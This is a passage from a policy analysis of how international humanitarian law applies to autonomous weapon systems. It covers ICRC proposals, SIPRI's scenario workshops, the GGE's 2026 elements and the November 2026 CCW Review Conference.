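Most workshop participants thought that using AWS against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, causes fewer legal problems than using them against objects that become military through their location, purpose or use. There are two separate reasons for this, which are often conflated in the discussion.

A tank's status as a lawful target rarely changes, so a judgement about it lasts longer than one about a bridge. A munition can find a bridge easily because it does not move, but finding it does not establish that it is still a lawful target. An object's purpose is even harder to judge, because it depends on what the enemy intends to do.

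The other reason is that some military targets look more like civilian objects than others do. The ICRC notes that a weapon set to detect the sonar signature and shape of a military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. One set to detect the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have borrowed may well strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

According to Bruun and colleagues, the majority's reason is that the status of objects military by nature "never changes". This is slightly too strong. Destroying even a tank must offer a definite military advantage at the time, and destroying a wreck that the enemy has abandoned may offer none. The ICRC more carefully describes the contribution of such objects to military action as only "less variable".

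The ICRC wants states to limit AWS to targets that are military by nature, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked the GGE to restore such a limit, which earlier drafts of the GGE's elements had contained. This would be a new rule, because existing law lets an attacker strike a civilian truck while soldiers are using it. States can agree that tanks are easier targets without agreeing that attacking bridges or trucks with an AWS is unlawful. One workshop participant thought that the legal category matters less than whether engineers can translate the target into technical indicators. This is a fair point about recognising targets, but it does not help with a bridge whose legal status has changed while its appearance has not.

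### Weapons that target people

The case for a ban is strongest for anti-personnel AWS, which select people as targets. In May 2021, the ICRC recommended ruling out their use on ethical grounds and to protect civilians and soldiers who are hors de combat. It thought states would best achieve this by prohibiting AWS "designed or used to apply force against persons" (ICRC 2022). Laurent Gisel, who speaks for the ICRC on the subject and took part in SIPRI's workshop, stressed in August 2026 that the ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. It wants bans on the unpredictable and anti-personnel kinds (Al-Monitor 2026).

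The ICRC's current legal argument relies mainly on how quickly people gain and lose protection, and how much this depends on context. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy does not, and the two may look identical. A soldier bending to lay down a rifle makes much the same movements as one about to shoulder it. There is no agreed sign of surrender. The ICRC notes that some states, including France and Belgium, take a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, take it as a wish to negotiate.

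If an army released a swarm that could not recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers, it might also violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC asks for a new prohibition on anti-personnel AWS because it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations, but it does not conclude that every such weapon is already unlawful. In August 2026 it proposed a text for the prohibition, after finding none in the GGE's draft elements. The text covers weapons that react to a person's "presence, proximity or contact", as anti-personnel mines do, and weapons whose target profile represents a person. On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, renewed the call for a ban.

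The ICRC's proposal classifies weapons by what their sensors are meant to detect. A munition that targets tanks also kills their crews, and it may be no better than one that targets people at detecting that a crew has opened the hatch to surrender. The distinction is still useful because a weapon that targets tanks will seldom select a farmer on foot as a target, though this means it protects civilians more fully than soldiers.

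Several states and experts at the workshop acknowledged that the legal case against anti-personnel AWS relies on the limits of current recognition technology, which might one day match or surpass human ability. Like Heller's argument about visible signs, the prospect of better technology is a fairly strong reply on surrender and injury, and the dispute about white flags confuses soldiers as much as it would a machine. The reply is weaker on the weapon thief, whose protection depends on a motive that cameras cannot detect.

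Better recognition would not remove the risk of misuse either, because someone who wanted to kill prisoners could switch off a weapon's ability to recognise surrender, however accurate it was. The ICRC also fears that police forces would use anti-personnel AWS where human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

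## What did the report ask states to do, and what have they done since?

When governments try to agree on general limits for AWS, they keep concluding that the right limits depend on the weapon and its surroundings, as in the example of the tank-hunting munitions in the two valleys. Bruun and colleagues call this the "context dependency problem". Their main recommendation is that states review the rules of IHL against specific scenarios, discussing one weapon in one situation at a time.

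### What scenarios can show

Bruun and colleagues expect such discussions to help in three ways. States could identify designs and uses that IHL already prohibits or restricts. They could specify what the law requires of each person involved, including what a commander must know and which tasks she may leave to the machine. They could also find cases that the law allows but they would still want to rule out for ethical or policy reasons.

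Delegates could, for instance, judge two versions of the commander's search for tanks that differ only in length, one lasting fifteen minutes and the other three hours. If they all approved of the shorter search but a third objected to the longer one, they would know that they disagree about how long her judgement stays valid. Anyone who objected even to the shorter one would have to explain whether the reason was legal or moral.

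Agreement on a few selected scenarios may not yield a general rule. If a scenario has five features, such as the target, the terrain and the length of the search, and each can take three values, there are 243 combinations. Delegates could discuss only a few of them, and whoever chose those few could influence the result. Two delegates might also call the same strike unlawful for different reasons and then disagree about the next one. A government that owns a weapon like the one in a scenario also has a reason to avoid a clear verdict.

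Bruun and colleagues can answer that they promise only "more focused and constructive discussions", which do not require a general rule. In *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), Bruun goes further and suggests that limits found in specific scenarios can "arguably" be generalised to wider categories. This is most plausible when two scenarios differ in only one feature, because a different verdict then shows that the feature matters. Common-law courts develop rules from individual cases in a similar way, but the verdicts in an exercise are not binding, whereas court rulings can bind later courts.

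### Exercises in Stockholm and Geneva

SIPRI tried the method itself on 22 and 23 January 2024, with Swedish, Dutch and Swiss funding. It invited military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents to Stockholm, along with experts from universities, civil society and the ICRC. Bruun thanks 22 experts by name. Four of them also attended the 2022 workshop, and another, Goussac, co-wrote the 2023 report.

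The participants assessed variations on two invented loitering munitions. The Alpha-100 attacks armoured vehicles, and the Beta-100 attacks people. They discussed which people and objects should never be targets, whether armed forces may ever use autonomous weapons where civilians are present, and how predictable, controllable and traceable the weapons should be.

States shared assumptions about complying with IHL and holding people accountable for violations, but drew different limits from them. They disagreed most notably about types of target, places of use and certain ways of processing data. Bruun found that they did seem to agree that targeting decisions ultimately lie with people. States should therefore prohibit or restrict any design or use that prevents users from exercising agency, meaning that they can reasonably anticipate and control what the weapon does.

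These disagreements resemble those at the 2022 workshop, so vagueness cannot have been their only cause. Bruun attributes them largely to different readings of IHL and different values. Participants often relied on ethical concerns to set limits but rarely explained those concerns in depth, so the exercise only partly achieved the third purpose of the recommendation. Bruun still considers the format useful because it let participants get past the context dependency problem and discuss their concerns in more detail. This is SIPRI's assessment of its own exercise, but the fact that it reports disagreements makes the assessment more credible.

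SIPRI wanted the exercise to help states work out a "two-tiered approach", which would ban some AWS and regulate the rest. Arms control treaties, including the CCW's protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, often have this structure. But states had not agreed how to divide the tiers. One proposal would ban "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones, while another would put the rules on development in one tier and the rules on use in the other. In Bruun's version, the first tier bans types and uses of AWS that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the second sets limits and requirements for all others. Context therefore matters mainly in the second tier, where a munition might be acceptable in one place but not in another.

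According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) presented a field manual to delegates at the Geneva talks on 3 March 2026. The manual contains realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and conflicts involving armed groups, with questions to guide the legal analysis. From 31 August to 3 September, during the GGE's final session, UNIDIR held four workshops using scenarios from its *Scenario Compendium*.

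These workshops came close to what Bruun and colleagues recommended, because any GGE delegate could attend. But attendance was voluntary, each workshop lasted ninety minutes, and delegates had only a few days left to agree on a text.

### From the 2023 report to the set of elements

In its formal sessions, the GGE mainly negotiated text. In May 2023, two months after SIPRI published its report, the group concluded that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Later that year, the CCW's member states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The last phrase allowed governments to work on the same document whether or not they wanted a treaty.

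The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as delegations commented. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, contains only provisional wording, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The group adopted the final version on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Human Rights Watch says the session ended early on 5 September, because delegates had stopped the clock to finish their work.

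The elements are not binding, even though states reached consensus on them. Before the adoption, Turkey said for the record that "must" in the text reflects only each state's existing obligations. It also opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding instrument, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

### How the elements treat the disputed points

This comparison relies on descriptions of the adopted text by the chair, delegations and campaigners, because the text itself was not available. Details taken from a draft are labelled as such. The most detailed descriptions are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the adoption. At that meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

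Austria did not name those delegations, but Human Rights Watch (2026) identifies Russia and the United States as two of the states that weakened the text. It reports that the final version omits ethical considerations and references to design and development, and that it covers only IHL, whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. In den Bosch used the slightly broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict" when presenting the elements. The omission of ethics matters for the SIPRI recommendation because one purpose of the scenarios was to find limits that go beyond the law.

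The elements cover weapons based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. On the day of the adoption, In den Bosch also recorded the group's understanding of the phrase "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, it means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system chooses within it, as with a munition that searches for any tank in a valley, the system still counts as a LAWS. This resembles the dispute over "a specific military objective", but the group's understanding settles only which weapons the elements cover, not whether an attack on a class of targets is lawful.

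According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft prohibited using a LAWS if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Another paragraph required the weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but delegations removed those four terms. According to In den Bosch, the final text requires more generally that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The prohibition probably survived in some form, since France said that the adopted report contains clear prohibitions. If so, a commander would still need to know what her munitions are likely to do, but lawyers reviewing the weapon would have fewer agreed technical criteria for deciding whether she can know this.

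Delegations disagreed for longer about human judgement and control. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported that they spent part of their September 2025 session debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. The phrase acknowledged that the requirement depends on context but didn't specify what each context requires. The United States described the final text as referring to "control and human judgment", and Italy said that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to put "human" before both terms, but the American description suggests that in the final text it applies only to judgement.

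Turkey declared that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Panama regretted that the text had lost measures on how to apply judgement and control in practice. The elements therefore do not seem to specify when a person must exercise judgement. The commander who assesses her attack at 06:00 and never looks at the vehicle a munition finds at 08:40 could probably still claim to have exercised control.

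Limits on targets made little progress. The restriction to objects that are military by nature, which the ICRC wants back, was still in the draft of December 2025 but was gone by July 2026. In den Bosch's outline of the final elements does not mention this restriction, a ban on anti-personnel weapons, or limits on area or duration. A short outline could easily omit such details, so this is weak evidence that the text contains none.

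An earlier draft addressed learning during use by allowing only a human to change a system's target and mission parameters. This provision, which Human Rights Watch wanted to keep, would have ruled out a munition that rewrites its own target profile. Turkey was still interpreting a paragraph about mission parameters hours before the adoption, but the following week France listed limits on systems changing these parameters among the missing elements. Delegations therefore seem to have deleted or weakened the provision very late. France and the United States both want further work on legal reviews of modified systems, which would also matter for weapons that learn.

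The same draft required that people be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Neither In den Bosch's outline nor Human Rights Watch's list of deletions mentions this requirement, so it is unclear from these accounts whether it was kept.

### Did the SIPRI report influence the talks?

The elements resemble the report's findings. They cover points on which Bruun and colleagues found wide agreement, such as foreseeable effects and human responsibility, and appear to contain little on disputed ones, such as unpredictability and the timing of human judgement. This suggests that Bruun and colleagues described governments' views accurately. The same views shaped both documents, so the resemblance does not show that delegates followed the report.

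The clearest sign of the report's influence is in SIPRI's own later work. Bruun cites it in 2024, together with the 2021 report, for the finding that states struggle to identify limits in the abstract. The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 does not cite it. Neither In den Bosch, when he presented the elements, nor the American, Russian and Austrian delegations, when they responded, mentioned it. Short diplomatic statements are unlikely to include citations, so these omissions are weak evidence that the report had no influence. The report may also have had an effect through the government lawyers who came to Stockholm, but their attendance alone does not show that they changed their governments' positions.

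Some of the ideas also have other origins. On 6 March 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom and four other states submitted draft articles with prohibitions and other regulatory measures. SIPRI published its report the same month. Argentina and thirteen other states submitted a rival draft protocol in May. SIPRI and the ICRC had already used scenarios by 2020, and UNIDIR had published a summary of its own table-top exercises in 2021. UNIDIR's compendium could therefore have grown out of its own earlier work.

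### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE left the decision about its future to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. At the September meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Austria had said it wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol and argued that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. The ICRC, commenting on the July draft, had also urged states to begin negotiating a binding instrument in 2027.

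Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control is important for complying with IHL, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It also argued that LAWS could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted discussions to continue in the GGE.

The United States praised the elements and asked for more time to clarify how existing IHL applies. It proposed a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, subgroups on legal or technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law in practice. Of these positions, the American one is closest to the work that Bruun and colleagues recommended, and a legal subgroup would be a good place to test scenarios. But further study can also delay a decision on new rules, which is why Austria objected to more deliberation.

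Support for negotiations had grown in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. This majority was not enough, because the conference also decides by consensus.

Before the conference, Austria, Brazil and five other states proposed opening negotiations, but did not succeed. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Like the 2023 mandate, this compromise lets delegations work on a text without deciding what legal force it will have.

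The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators argued over a few words until after four in the morning. Some observers and former military officers now want states to consider a process outside the CCW, so that one country could not block the rest. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and Russia, which does not, had both warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere.
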